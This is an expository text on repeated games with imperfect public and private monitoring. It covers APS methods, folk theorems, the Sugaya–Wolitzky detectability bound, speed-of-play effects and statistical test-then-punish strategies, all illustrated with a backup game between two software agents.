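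In the backup game with one shared alarm, p = 0.05, q = 0.95 and δ = 0.99, a payoff of 0 passes the test because both agents can delete their copies and promise 0 again. A payoff of 1.944 passes if both store, promise 1.944 after no alarm and promise 1.933 after an alarm. The expected promise is then 1.9439, and 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × 1.9439 equals 1.944. An agent that deletes its copy gains 0.01 today in these averaged units but loses the same amount, 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.0112, from its expected promises. The agents can deliver the 1.933 with the lottery of tolerant grim trigger, which ends cooperation for good after about one alarm in 173.

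Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti also showed that the set of all perfect public equilibrium payoffs passes its own test, so it is the largest bounded set that does. A computer can approximate it by starting with all feasible payoffs, discarding those that fail, and repeating the test on what remains.

When they applied the method to cartels, they found that the best symmetric scheme moves only between the best equilibrium and the worst. Pearce, quoted in *Green Porter model and APS1986* (2010), explains that firms could punish more mildly after a wider range of prices, but this would distinguish less well between compliance and cheating. Firms do better by reserving the harshest punishment for the most suspicious prices. As a result, each firm only ever produces one of two quantities.

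### When the record shows only a failure

When a service tests both copies and posts a single result, "failed" is equally strong evidence against each agent. If the punishment hurts both, their payoff can't exceed the ceiling of 2 − g/(L − 1) derived earlier, which is 1.944 in the example. Wolitzky explains why asymmetric punishments, which take value from one agent after a failure and give it to the other, don't restore full efficiency here. If agent 1 must compensate agent 2 after each failure, agent 1 is deterred from deleting its copy, but agent 2 now gains twice by deleting, once from the deletion itself and again from the more frequent compensation.

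*An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting* (Radner, Myerson and Maskin, 1986) found the same problem in a game where two partners choose how hard to work. Their project succeeds with probability a₁ + a₂, the sum of their efforts, or with certainty if the sum exceeds 1. Each partner gets 1 from a success and 0 from a failure, minus ka² for its own effort a. Neither sees the other's effort, and because the probability of success depends only on the sum, the outcomes can't show which partner held back.

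When k = 2.8, the value in the paper's illustration, partners who meet once each supply an effort of 0.179 and expect a payoff of 0.268. Efforts of 0.357 each would maximize their joint payoff and give each partner 0.357. Yet in every equilibrium of the repeated game, their average payoff is at most 1 − k/4, or 0.30, however patient they are.

The proof resembles the method of Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti. Suppose an equilibrium gives the partners the highest average payoff that any equilibrium can. They can't expect more than this average after the first round, even if the project succeeds, so the incentive to work has to come from losses after failure. At the best joint efforts, the project fails 29% of the time even if nobody shirks, so the partners would often bear those losses.

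The equilibrium that achieves 0.30 avoids this loss by having each partner supply an effort of 0.5, which is 40% more than would be best for the two of them. That effort guarantees success, so a failure would prove that someone had shirked, and the partners would then revert permanently to the efforts of the one-off game. Because neither partner shirks in equilibrium, this punishment never takes place.

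Partners who don't discount the future can reach the efficient payoff, but partners with a discount factor δ just below 1 fall short of it by an amount that doesn't shrink to zero as δ approaches 1. Results for perfectly patient players therefore don't always hold for very patient ones.

Radner and colleagues contrast this with a principal and an agent, where only the agent's effort is hard to observe. Rewarding the agent can then lower the principal's payoff, and taking a reward away can raise it, so patient players can come close to efficiency. When one program buys a service from another through a payment system that records every transfer, only the seller's conduct is uncertain, so noisy measurements of quality need not cause a lasting loss.

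### When the record names a suspect

Suppose now that the service posts a separate result for each copy and that the agents can pay each other. A copy fails the test with probability p = 0.05 if the agent responsible stored it and q = 0.95 if the agent didn't. Wolitzky shows that the agents can cooperate without any loss, provided payments are visible. An agent whose copy fails the test pays the other 1/(q − p), or 1.11. Deleting a copy gains an agent 1 but raises its expected payments by 0.9 × 1.11, which is also 1. When both agents store their copies, each pays and receives about 0.056 a round on average, so the payments cancel and each agent's average payoff is exactly 2. If refusing to pay leads to permanent defection, an agent prefers to pay whenever δ is at least 0.357.

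Payments can deter deletion even if the service is much worse than this at identifying the culprit. Suppose it raises one alarm, with p = 0.05 and q = 0.95 as before, and then names a suspect, who has to pay the other agent. False alarms fall equally on both agents. After a real deletion, the service names the right agent with probability a, so the deletion raises the culprit's expected net payment by 0.95(2a − 1) times the size of the payment. If a = 0.9, a payment of 1.32 deters deletion. If a = 0.51, the payment must be about 53, and the agents are willing to make it only if δ is at least 0.963, but they still average 2. If a = 0.5, no payment deters deletion.

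Agents that can't make payments can transfer value through their later play. In the example of the service with separate results, the agents can keep a running balance. An alarm against one agent alone moves the balance one step against it, and simultaneous alarms cancel. Both agents keep storing copies until one of them reaches an agreed debt limit. The debtor must then store its copy while its partner deletes its own, until the debtor's copy has passed two tests. Passing them reduces the debt by one step.

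During repayment the debtor gets −1 a round and its partner gets 3, so the pair still gets less in total than when both cooperate. But false alarms fall on each agent equally often and mostly cancel out, so repayment is rare when the debt limit is high. The next table gives the average discounted payoff starting from a balance of zero, for debt limits at which neither agent gains by deviating.

| Discount factor δ | Debt limit in steps | Average payoff |
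|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 3 | 1.969 |
| 0.999 | 10 | 1.992 |
| 0.9999 | 30 | 1.997 |

The loss vanishes as δ approaches 1. If the service ran the same two tests but posted only whether at least one copy had failed, the false-alarm rate would be 0.0975 and the detection rate 0.9525. The earlier formula would then give a ceiling of 1.886 at every δ, and the difference would be due entirely to posting one result instead of two.

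The debt limit has to suit the agents' patience. With a limit of 10 at δ = 0.99, the agents would usually be so far from the next repayment that one more alarm would hardly matter to them, so both would delete their copies.

### The folk theorem of Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin

Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin proved in 1994 that patient players can shift value in this way in a large class of games if the signals meet two conditions.

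Individual full rank means that a player's actions produce linearly independent distributions of signals, given what the other players do. The player therefore cannot disguise one action as a random mixture of their other actions. The shared alarm meets this condition because deletion raises the alarm rate from 0.05 to 0.95.

Pairwise full rank also requires the signals to distinguish one player's deviations from another's. If player i has m actions and player j has n, then i can produce m signal distributions while the others play as agreed, and j can produce n. The distribution under agreed play is counted in both groups, so at most m + n − 1 of the distributions can be linearly independent. Pairwise full rank holds when exactly m + n − 1 of them are.

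The maximum in the backup game is three. The distributions below are for the service that identifies the right suspect nine times in ten.

| | No alarm | Agent 1 named | Agent 2 named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both store | 0.95 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Agent 1 deletes | 0.05 | 0.855 | 0.095 |
| Agent 2 deletes | 0.05 | 0.095 | 0.855 |

These rows are linearly independent. If the service chose the suspect by tossing a coin, the last two rows would be identical and the condition would fail. It also fails for any alarm with only two possible results, even one that detects one agent's deletions better than the other's.

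Wolitzky's version of the theorem assumes that the set of feasible payoffs above the minmax has full dimension, and that pairwise full rank holds at every efficient combination of actions (one where no player could do better without another doing worse). Sufficiently patient players can then sustain, in a perfect public equilibrium, any payoffs inside that set that are better for everyone than some stage-game equilibrium. If individual full rank also holds at the combinations of actions that hold players to their minmax payoffs, sufficiently patient players can sustain any payoffs inside the set.

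The proof applies the method of Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti to a set of payoffs with a smooth boundary, just inside the feasible region. To deter a deviation, promised future payoffs need to vary only by an amount proportional to 1 − δ. Near the smooth boundary, they can shift from one player to another by an amount proportional to √(1 − δ), which is much larger when δ is close to 1. The players can therefore punish one player and compensate another while staying inside the set. Similarly, in the backup game, one alarm moves the balance a single step, while more patient agents can allow a higher debt limit.

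The theorem doesn't specify how patient the players must be. When the signals barely distinguish two deviations, the required promises vary widely and δ has to be very close to 1, as with the service that is right 51% of the time. *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) shows that in any equilibrium, a player's gain from a deviation, averaged over the course of play, can't exceed the square root of the product of δ/(1 − δ), the variance of the player's payoff, and a measure of how far the deviation shifts the signals. If a log becomes less informative while δ stays the same, cooperation eventually fails even if the log still meets both rank conditions.

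The proof also offers little that a programmer could implement. In *Test-then-Punish*, Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026) describe it as non-constructive and instead propose strategies built on explicit statistical tests.

### Strategies that work at every high discount factor

Many of these constructions assume that everyone knows δ exactly, which is doubtful for software agents because one operator may not know how patient another is. The lottery that leads to permanent defection after one alarm in 173 is calibrated for δ = 0.99. It no longer deters deletion at δ = 0.98. It still does at δ = 0.9999, but the average payoff falls to 0.51 because the agents almost always reach permanent defection early in a very long relationship.

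Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, examine what still holds if the same combination of strategies must be an equilibrium at every sufficiently high discount factor δ. They name such equilibria after David Blackwell, who proposed the corresponding standard for single decision-makers in 1962.

This standard mainly rules out deliberate randomisation. A player is willing to randomise between two moves only if they give the same total payoff. The difference in total payoff is today's difference, plus δ times the next round's, plus δ² times that of the round after, and so on. If this sum is zero for a whole range of δ, every term must be zero, so the two moves must give the same payoff today and in each later round.

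When the signals are noisy, this condition is almost impossible to satisfy, because the two moves usually change the probabilities of different signals and later play has to respond to those signals to deter deviations. Cavounidis and colleagues prove that without a shared random draw, players in almost all games with public signals can use only non-random actions and stage-game equilibria.

Players who can't randomise may have to settle for lower payoffs. In one prisoner's dilemma, the bad signal appears with probability 0.1 if both players cooperate, 0.2 if one defects and 0.9 if both do. Without randomising, very patient players can average at most 1 each in a symmetric outcome. If each sometimes defects deliberately, a defection by the other is much easier to detect, and they can reach about 1.04. They can get the extra 0.04 only if they know δ precisely.

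Threats can also weaken even when players see every action. In another example, an opponent that randomises can hold a player's payoff down to 1/2. If the same punishment must work at every high δ, the lowest payoff the opponent can impose is 3/4, and without randomising it is 1.

The folk theorem for public signals still largely holds. Cavounidis and colleagues recover it by assuming pairwise full rank at all non-random combinations of actions and a technical condition, with a higher floor on payoffs than the usual minmax. The running balance in the backup game is an equilibrium that meets their standard. With a debt limit of 3, it involves no randomising and deters deletion whenever δ is at least 0.99. Very patient agents could earn more with a higher limit, but they still average about 1.96 with this one.

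The result depends on a shared record. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with private signals that are independent given the players' actions, Cavounidis and colleagues find that the only equilibrium outcome that meets their standard is defection in every round.

### Designing a shared log

A shared log first needs a separate result for each agent. Wolitzky notes that if agents know their own payoffs and each result depends on only one agent's conduct, the version of the folk theorem with stage-game equilibria as threats needs no rank condition. Otherwise the log needs enough different entries. For two agents with four possible actions each, pairwise full rank requires at least seven entries, so a pass/fail field isn't enough. Kandori showed in 1992 that merging entries or adding noise to them can't enlarge the set of equilibrium payoffs when a shared random draw is available.

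The agents should compute balances and punishments from the log alone. An agent that stored its copy and sees an alarm against itself knows the alarm is false, but it has to pay anyway, because if a denial could cancel the debt, an agent that had deleted its copy would deny it too. Payments between innocent agents cancel over time only if false alarms fall on both equally, so a designer should check whether the test wrongly fails one agent's copies more often, perhaps because that agent's storage responds more slowly.

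Agents may not know the log's error rates. Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2010), in *Repeated Games Where the Payoffs and Monitoring Structure Are Unknown*, give conditions under which a folk theorem holds even when players are uncertain about both their payoffs and how the signals depend on their actions. A designer can leave a margin for error by setting payments higher than the estimated rates require. If payments cost nothing to make and false alarms are balanced, doubling the payments leaves average payoffs unchanged, though agents must be somewhat more patient to keep paying.

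Naming a suspect also gives each agent a reason to sabotage its partner. With a payment of 1.11 per alarm, an agent can profit by making its partner's copy fail a test, for example by flooding the partner with requests during the check. With a single joint result, the same sabotage would get both agents punished. Sabotage counts as another action in the theorem, and pairwise full rank fails if sabotage produces the same log entries as a deletion by the victim. A log used to assign blame therefore has to record enough about each test, such as the traffic at the time, to distinguish sabotage from deletion.

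## Speed of play and the accumulation of evidence

Two programs that review their dealings once an hour could easily do so once a second. If their relationship has a 1% chance of ending in any given hour, this raises δ from 0.99 to about 0.999997, and patient players can usually sustain more cooperation. But extra rounds don't always bring extra evidence. They do if a monitoring service runs a fresh test of both copies in every round, with the same p and q, and faster play then works like greater patience. Other evidence arrives at a rate that doesn't depend on the length of a round. The owner of a damaged backup discovers the damage when they need the file, and agents that check the log every second won't find it any sooner. In that case, shorter rounds reduce both the gain from deviating in a single round and the information that round provides about the deviation.

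This is why Pearce and colleagues, in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, analyze shorter rounds and a lower interest rate separately. When monitoring is imperfect and the interest rate is already low, lowering it further makes more cooperation possible, but shortening the rounds makes less possible, as does giving players accumulated information sooner.

### Bad news and silence

Suppose two agents in the backup game each earn 2 an hour if both store their copies, and an agent gains g = 1 an hour by deleting its copy. The service now counts read errors, which occur at random at an average rate of 1 an hour if both agents store their copies and 5 an hour if one has deleted. The agents can change their actions every Δ hours, and they treat any error during a round as an alarm. The chance of an alarm in a round is then p = 1 − e^(−Δ) if both store and q = 1 − e^(−5Δ) if one deletes.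 As Δ shrinks, the likelihood ratio L = q/p approaches 5. By the formula for a shared alarm, punishing both agents lowers each one's payoff by g/(L − 1), so the loss approaches g/4, or 0.25 an hour.

Suppose the service counts successful retrievals instead, which occur 5 times an hour if both agents store and once an hour if one has deleted. The alarm is a round with no retrieval. Its probability is p = e^(−5Δ) if both store and q = e^(−Δ) if one has deleted, so L = q/p = e^(4Δ), which approaches 1 as rounds get shorter.

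| Length of round | Hourly loss from punishing any error | Hourly loss from punishing silence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| 10 minutes | 0.37 | 1.06 |
| 1 minute | 0.26 | 14.5 |
| 1 second | 0.25 | 900 |

A minute passes without a retrieval 92% of the time when both agents store their copies and 98% of the time when one doesn't. Agents that punished every minute without a retrieval would therefore be punishing nearly all the time. Once rounds are shorter than about six minutes, the loss from punishment exceeds the 2 an hour that cooperation is worth, and cooperation collapses. More patience doesn't help, because the loss doesn't depend on δ.

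Cooperation based on read errors survives fast play, but the agents would still do better with longer rounds. With half-hour rounds, they could wait for three or more errors in a round before punishing, which cuts the loss from 0.75 to 0.03. With one-second rounds, even two errors in the same round are extremely rare. Punishing only when that happens would deter deletion only if the punishment lowered each agent's payoff by about 300, but a relationship with an expected length of 100 hours is worth at most 200.

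The collapse in the retrieval example comes from punishing both agents. Suppose instead that the service counts retrievals separately for each copy, at the same rates, and each agent pays the other 0.25 whenever it retrieves its data from the other's copy. An agent that deletes the copy it holds loses four payments an hour, which cancels its gain of 1. If both store, each pays and receives 1.25 an hour on average, so neither loses overall. This scheme works for rounds of any length.

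### Continuous noise

Errors and retrievals are separate events, but many measurements, such as market prices or average response times, fluctuate continuously. *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* (Sannikov and Skrzypacz, 2007) shows that cooperation based on such measurements can be impossible when players react quickly. It studies two firms in a market like Green and Porter's, except that the firms can change output very often and the noise in the price is continuous. As the time between decisions goes to zero, the highest profits the firms can sustain fall to those of the one-off game.

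A version of the backup game shows how this happens when both agents bear the punishment. Suppose both see a noisy reading of the system's performance. Its hourly total follows a normal distribution, and deletion by one agent lowers the mean of that total by two standard deviations. The agents expect to interact for 100 hours, and they punish when a round's reading falls below a cutoff. With one-hour rounds, they can set the cutoff so low that false alarms almost never occur, and each earns just under 2 an hour. With one-minute rounds, a deletion lowers the mean reading by only about a quarter of that minute's standard deviation, and each agent earns about 1.43 an hour under the best cutoff. With ten-second rounds, no cutoff can sustain cooperation, and each earns 0.

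Very long rounds also prevent cooperation. If each round lasted more than 110 hours, δ would fall below 1/3, the minimum needed for grim trigger to sustain cooperation with a perfect alarm. Sannikov and Skrzypacz likewise find that collusive profits are highest when rounds are of intermediate length.

Comparing rounds of length Δ with rounds of length 2Δ shows the effect of speed. Longer rounds increase the gain from a single deviation, which makes cooperation harder, but they also give the players more information before they decide whether to punish. If a player must keep its action fixed for the whole of 2Δ, the others can run one test on the combined evidence, which deters deviation with fewer false alarms than two separate tests. For short rounds, the advantage of the combined test outweighs the larger gain from deviating.

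The order in which the limits are taken matters. If the length of a round stays fixed and the interest rate goes to zero, the firms can approach full collusion, because very low prices are strong evidence of cheating and patient firms can punish only when prices fall that low. This differs from the partnership game of Radner, Myerson and Maskin, where a failure is only weak evidence of cheating and some loss remains at every discount factor. If the interest rate stays fixed and the rounds shrink, Sannikov and Skrzypacz find that no collusion survives.

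Payments, which solved the problem with retrievals, don't help in this model. The price reflects only total output, so a payment that discourages one firm from overproducing distorts the other firm's incentives. A separate measurement for each firm helps less if the measurements are highly correlated.

Sannikov and Skrzypacz illustrate the problem with the cartel that fixed the price of lysine, an amino acid used in animal feed. Its members first agreed on a target price. When the price fell, the European firms blamed the American producer ADM, which was overproducing, but they couldn't prove it from the price alone. The cartel then had its trade association collect each firm's output every month, and a firm that had sold more than its share had to buy lysine from those that had sold less. This arrangement identified the offender and let a month of evidence accumulate before anyone acted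 on it. Other cartels made their members less flexible. The American sugar trust, for example, imposed strict rules on the contracts its members could offer customers.

In a laboratory experiment reported in *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo had subjects play a repeated quantity-setting game with noisy prices and varied how long subjects had to wait before changing output. The ability to react quickly no longer helped subjects collude when monitoring was imperfect.

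### A general bound on incentives

These results depend on particular kinds of signal. The square-root bound from Sugaya and Wolitzky applies to almost any signal, whether the players see it publicly or privately. In full, it states that in every Nash equilibrium, for every player i and every manipulation s,

gᵢ(s, α) ≤ √( δ/(1 − δ) × χ²ᵢ(s, α) × Vᵢ(α) ).

The terms have the following meanings.

- α is the occupation measure, which gives the discounted share of all rounds that each combination of actions takes up over the whole relationship.
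- s is a manipulation, a rule by which player i replaces the actions it is supposed to take with others, such as "delete whenever you should store".
- gᵢ(s, α) is the player's average gain in the current round from using the manipulation, given the mix of actions in α.
- χ²ᵢ(s, α) is the manipulation's detectability. For each signal, take the proportional change in its probability that the manipulation causes, square it, and average the squares using the equilibrium probabilities. For a two-valued alarm this gives (q − p)²/(p(1 − p)), which is 17.1 when p = 0.05 and q = 0.95.
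- Vᵢ(α) is the variance of the player's stage-game payoff under α.

The bound assumes that every possible signal can occur after any combination of actions, so no signal proves a deviation. Suppose both agents in the backup game store their copies in every round. Their payoff is then always 2, so its variance is 0 and the right-hand side of the bound is 0. But an agent gains 1 by deleting, so this can't be an equilibrium. To cooperate, agents must accept some variation in their payoffs, because future payoffs have to depend on the signals.

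Sugaya and Wolitzky prove the bound for what they call the blind game, in which a neutral mediator sees all the signals and privately recommends an action to each player, while the players see no signals. This gives the players the widest possible range of equilibria for a given amount of information. Two agents therefore can't avoid the bound by pooling their logs or hiring a trusted coordinator to read them, and instead need more informative logs or more patience.

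The square root comes from looking at the whole relationship instead of one round. Players can create a strong incentive in one round by making all later payoffs depend on what happens in it, but this leaves less variation in payoffs to create incentives in other rounds. The proof first finds how much a player's expected future payoff must vary to deter a manipulation in one round. This minimum variance is proportional to the square of the gain divided by the detectability. The proof then adds up these requirements over all rounds, with discounting, and shows that the total can't exceed the variation that the stage-game payoffs supply. Earlier bounds that treated each history separately grew in proportion to 1/(1 − δ), whereas this one grows with the square root of δ/(1 − δ).

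Sugaya and Wolitzky apply the bound to a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 1, mutual defection 0, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 2 while the cooperator gets −1. Each player's action produces its own public signal, which is correct with probability π. The players' average payoff can't exceed the larger of 1/2 and

1 − (1/5) × (1 − δ)/δ × π(1 − π)/(2π − 1)².

When signals are right 60% of the time (π = 0.6) and δ = 0.9, the limit is 0.87. If the signals are right only 51% of the time, the limit falls to 0.5 at the same δ. To bring it back to 0.87, the players need a δ of about 0.999, which means their relationship has to last roughly a hundred times as many rounds.

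The bound can be far from the actual limit in any one game. With the shared alarm at δ = 0.99 and the best one-round lottery, the average gain from deleting is 0.97, while the bound's right-hand side is about 13. The paper claims only that the bound is tight up to constant factors when discounting is slight and monitoring is weak. If detectability is small compared with 1 − δ for every manipulation, all equilibrium play is close to equilibrium play in the one-off game. Conversely, Sugaya and Wolitzky prove a folk theorem for public signals that give separate, independent evidence about each player. It requires that detectability be large compared with 1 − δ for any manipulation that always disobeys, that no signal be too rare, and that the set of payoffs at least as good for everyone as those of stage-game equilibria have full dimension. Almost all payoffs in that set can then be sustained.

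The gap between "small" and "large" detectability can be wide. In a version of their prisoner's dilemma with very frequent rounds, an average payoff of 0.9 requires detectability to be at least 2 times 1 − δ, but their construction guarantees that payoff only when detectability reaches about 340 times 1 − δ.

With very short rounds, detectability and 1 − δ shrink in proportion, so their ratio approaches a constant. If the agents expect to interact for 100 hours, this constant is about 1,600 for the read errors, 320 for the retrievals and 400 for the continuous reading. These ratios don't explain why shared punishments fail for the last two, because the bound also covers equilibria that treat the players differently. The folk theorem is consistent with the failure of cartels that watch a single price, since such a price gives no separate evidence about each firm. When signals do separate the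 players, cooperation depends on how much evidence the players receive before the future loses its value to them, not on the number of rounds in itself.

### Pooling evidence before acting on it

Agents can act quickly and still judge each other slowly, for example if the evidence is delayed. Suppose the agents in the retrieval example can still change their actions every minute, but the service publishes its shared count only every half hour. The agents punish only if the count shows no retrievals for that half hour. The loss falls from 14.5 an hour to 0.48, so cooperation is worth 1.52 instead of nothing. With hourly reports, the loss is 0.24.

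Suppose a block lasts T rounds and the agents punish only if every round in it produces an alarm. The chance of this is pᵀ if nobody deviates and qpᵀ⁻¹ if one agent deviates once, so the likelihood ratio is still L. The expected loss needed to deter one deviation is therefore unchanged, but the agents bear it once per block instead of once per round, which divides the loss per round by T. An agent that deviates m times multiplies the chance of punishment by Lᵐ, so each further deviation adds more to its expected loss than the previous one. The same method lets agents exceed the ceiling of 1.944 for the service with p = 0.05 and q = 0.95, because that ceiling was calculated for agents that learn each result immediately. If the service publishes results every two rounds and δ is close to 1, they can average about 1.972.

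Longer delays between reports need harsher punishments, because a block made up entirely of alarms becomes very rare even when one agent deviates. In the retrieval example, the punishment must lower each agent's payoff by about 36 when reports are hourly. If reports come every two hours, the loss must be about 5,300, far more than the relationship is worth, so the agents would need a less extreme test, such as a minimum number of retrievals.

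Roy Radner used tests of this kind in the 1980s to study principals who supervise agents. In a review phase, the players cooperate for a fixed number of rounds and then count the bad signals. If there are few enough, a new phase begins, and otherwise they punish. Suppose the monitoring service raises an alarm 40% of the time when both agents store and 60% when one deletes. Its likelihood ratio is 1.5, so agents that respond to each alarm separately can't sustain any cooperation. If they instead receive the results only every 100 rounds and punish after 51 or more alarms, honest agents fail 1.7% of reviews, while an agent that deletes in every round fails about 97%.

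Occasional deletions are harder to deter. One deletion raises the chance of failing the review by only 0.17 percentage points, so each failure must reduce an agent's payoff by nearly 600 times the gain from a deletion. At δ = 0.999 the multiple rises to about 640, because the punishment comes after the review. Agents this patient have enough future payoff to lose, and they average about 1.90. At δ = 0.99 the punishment can't be large enough, because an agent's whole future is worth no more than 200.

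These calculations require the results to stay secret until the review. Suppose instead that the agents can see the alarms as they occur, and there have been 20 in the first 60 rounds. Honest agents will see 20 or fewer about one time in six. An agent could then delete its copy in all 40 remaining rounds and still fail the review less than 2% of the time. It would gain 40 and lose about 10 in expected future payoffs. Sannikov and Skrzypacz describe the same problem with a two-period test. After a good first result a firm overproduces, and after a bad one it cuts output to avoid a price war. Each firm therefore expects the other to help offset a bad first result, so both overproduce from the start.

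A delayed log therefore has to be the agents' only source of evidence. If an agent can test its own backup during the phase, it will learn something about the result before the review, and the two agents may know different things.

### Statistical tests as triggers

Capitaine and colleagues give explicit strategies for pooling evidence, which they call test-then-punish. They compare these strategies with financial audits and with anti-doping programmes, which monitor an athlete's blood values over time and impose sanctions once the accumulated evidence makes it sufficiently unlikely that the athlete is clean.

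In their model, the players agree on mixed actions, which are probabilities of choosing each action, and afterwards see what each player did but not the probabilities it used. In the earlier arrangement, a shirking agent deletes its copy in three rounds out of five. If a shared random draw decides when the shirker may delete, its partner notices any extra deletion at once. If the shirker instead randomises privately, any one deletion is consistent with the agreement, and its partner can become suspicious only when there are too many. Faster play does make evidence accumulate faster here, because each round reveals an action.

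The first version of test-then-punish tests continuously. After each round, the players use past play to estimate the probability of each player's observed action, divide it by the agreed probability, and multiply that player's running product by the result. If a player keeps to the agreement, the product has an expected value of at most 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 1/γ is then at most γ. With two players and a total risk of false punishment of 5%, both players punish for ever once either product reaches 40.

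If the shirker deletes every time from the start, the product reaches 40 after 13 rounds. If it deletes 70% of the time instead of 60%, detection takes roughly 300 rounds on average. The paper's guarantee is much weaker. Its bound on expected detection time contains a term that grows with 1/ε⁵, where ε is the size of the smallest deviation worth detecting. Halving ε can therefore multiply that term by 32.

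The equilibrium result for this test covers only stationary deviations, in which a player uses the same wrong probabilities in every round. A player that changes its behaviour can exploit the test's long memory. After 10,000 rounds in which the shirker has deleted exactly 6,000 times, it can delete about 500 times in a row before the product reaches 40, because its past record keeps the estimated probability close to 60%. Capitaine and colleagues can therefore show only that these strategies form an approximate Nash equilibrium. They don't establish subgame perfection, because after some histories a player could deviate for a long time without being caught.

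Despite the run of 500 deletions, the shirker makes only about 200 more deletions than agreed in 10,500 rounds, or 2% of rounds. After a million rounds, the shirker could be about 2,200 deletions ahead without triggering punishment, or 0.2%. So if each deletion does the same harm, the restriction to stationary deviations matters little in a long relationship. It matters much more if deletions do most harm when they happen in a row, for example if the partner needs 500 consecutive backups after a disk failure.

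The second version divides play into batches of fixed length. At the end of each batch, the players compare the frequency of each action with its agreed probability and punish forever if the difference is too large. A good record in earlier batches doesn't protect a player, so the test works against any pattern of deviation and yields a form of subgame perfection. A player can still deviate within the permitted margin, or take its most profitable actions early in the batch, but Capitaine and colleagues show that it gains little from either if the players choose the batch length and margin well.

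This version has no overall limit on false punishment. If play never ends, some honest batch will eventually fail by chance with probability one. But this can take a very long time. For two players with two actions each and a tolerance of ε = 0.1, the paper's formula gives batches of about 1.1 million rounds. If the discount factor δ is the chance that play continues after each round, the formula also requires a δ high enough that play is expected to last 180 to 360 million rounds, or 160 to 320 batches. The chance of a false punishment in any one batch is then less than three in a billion, and the probability that the players ever punish wrongly is below one in a million.

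At a thousand rounds a second, such a batch lasts about 19 minutes and the relationship two to four days, which is feasible for software. The tolerance is a bigger problem. The paper measures payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1, while those in the backup game run from −1 to 3, so ε = 0.1 corresponds to 0.4 a round. This is exactly what the shirker would gain by deleting every time instead of 60% of the time, if nobody punished it. An equilibrium in which no player can gain more than 0.4 a round therefore doesn't rule out this deviation. Reducing ε to 0.01 lowers the limit to 0.04, but each batch then lasts 160 million rounds, or about 44 hours, and the relationship must last at least eight years. These are sufficient conditions, so shorter batches may work in practice.

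The batch test also relies on a weaker form of subgame perfection. At each point in time, the strategies need to be approximately optimal only after a set of histories with total probability at least 1 − ε when everyone follows the strategies. This definition can ignore histories that follow a deviation, so by itself it would allow the empty threats that ordinary subgame perfection rules out.

The strategies that Capitaine and colleagues construct don't take advantage of this. Their punishment, like Friedman's, is a stage-game equilibrium repeated forever, so the threat is credible. The exempted histories that cause trouble are mostly ones in which a player has been unlucky. Suppose the shirker has followed the agreement, but its random draws have produced far too many deletions by the middle of a batch. It would do better to store its copy more often than agreed for the rest of the batch,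 to avoid permanent punishment. This deviation would also help its partner.

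## When each agent has only its own private record

Suppose the monitoring service shuts down, and each agent in the backup game now tests the copy its partner holds. Only the agent that runs a test sees the result, an arrangement economists call private monitoring. Each test is wrong 5% of the time, so it fails with probability p = 0.05 if the partner stored the copy and q = 0.95 if the partner deleted it. The errors in the two tests are independent. Economists' standard example of private monitoring is the secret price cut, which George Stigler analysed in 1964. A firm whose sales fall can't tell whether a rival has undercut it or customers have lost interest, and the rival doesn't know that the firm's sales have fallen.

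These tests are as accurate as the old service's. Even so, the loss of the shared record is enough to break grim trigger.

### Why nobody carries out the threat

Suppose both agents are certain to start with grim trigger, and agent A's test fails in the first round. Grim trigger always begins with cooperation, so A knows that B stored the copy and that the failed test is an error. B's test of its own backup passed with probability 0.95, in which case B will go on cooperating. At δ = 0.9, A can expect to average 0.30 from then on if it starts the punishment, and 1.05 if it ignores the result and restarts grim trigger in the next round.

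A therefore ignores the failure, and B would do the same. But if neither acts on the first round's results, either could delete its copy in that round without consequence, so the plan to cooperate collapses. *The Analogical Foundations of Cooperation* (Jehiel and Samuelson, 2023) notes that making the private records more precise doesn't help. A shared alarm is just as likely to be false, but when it sounds, A expects B to defect, and A's best reply is to defect too.

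In *On the theory of repeated games with private information. I* (1991), Hitoshi Matsushima turned this reasoning into an impossibility result with three conditions.

- The players' signals are independent, given the actions they took.
- The players don't randomise.
- A player acts the same way after any two histories that leave it with the same beliefs about what the others have seen and done.

Under these conditions, the agents must play an equilibrium of the stage game in every round, which in the backup game means permanent defection. The proof starts from the first round. Since B's first action is certain, A learns nothing about it from its own test result, and since the errors are independent, A learns nothing about B's result either. A has the same beliefs after a pass as after a failure, so it must act the same way in round two. The same holds for B, so both agents' second actions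 are also certain in advance, and the argument repeats for each later round. Since no action affects what the partner does later, each agent chooses the action with the highest payoff in the current round.

The agents can cooperate whenever δ is at least 1/3 if their tests are perfect. But under Matsushima's conditions, they cannot cooperate at any δ if the tests err even once in a billion rounds. Jehiel and Samuelson observe that later authors restored cooperation by relaxing one or another of these conditions.

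### Beginning with some doubt

A learns nothing from a failed test only because A is certain that B cooperated. Sekiguchi (1997) removed that certainty in *Efficiency in repeated prisoner's dilemma with private monitoring* and obtained the first positive result for discounted games of this kind. Each player secretly chooses at the start between grim trigger and permanent defection, with probabilities that make the other player indifferent between the two.

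In the backup game at δ = 0.4, each agent chooses grim trigger with probability 0.89. An agent prefers to cooperate when it puts the chance that its partner is cooperating above 89%, and to defect when it puts the chance below that. If it cooperates in the first round and its test passes, its estimate rises to 94%. If the test fails, its estimate drops to 28%, because the partner may well have been defecting from the start. The agent then prefers to defect, which makes the threat of punishment credible. Each agent's payoff averages 1.63.

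The threat must also remain credible after many passes, when A is fairly sure that B started with grim trigger. *On the Role of Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring* (Sekiguchi, 2000) explains why it does. If A's test then fails, the failure may be an error and B may still be cooperating. Or B's test may have failed by mistake a round earlier, in which case B has begun to punish and A's test is right. These two explanations are equally likely because each requires exactly one error. B is defecting in every other explanation, so the chance that B is still cooperating is below one half. In the example, it is at most 46%.

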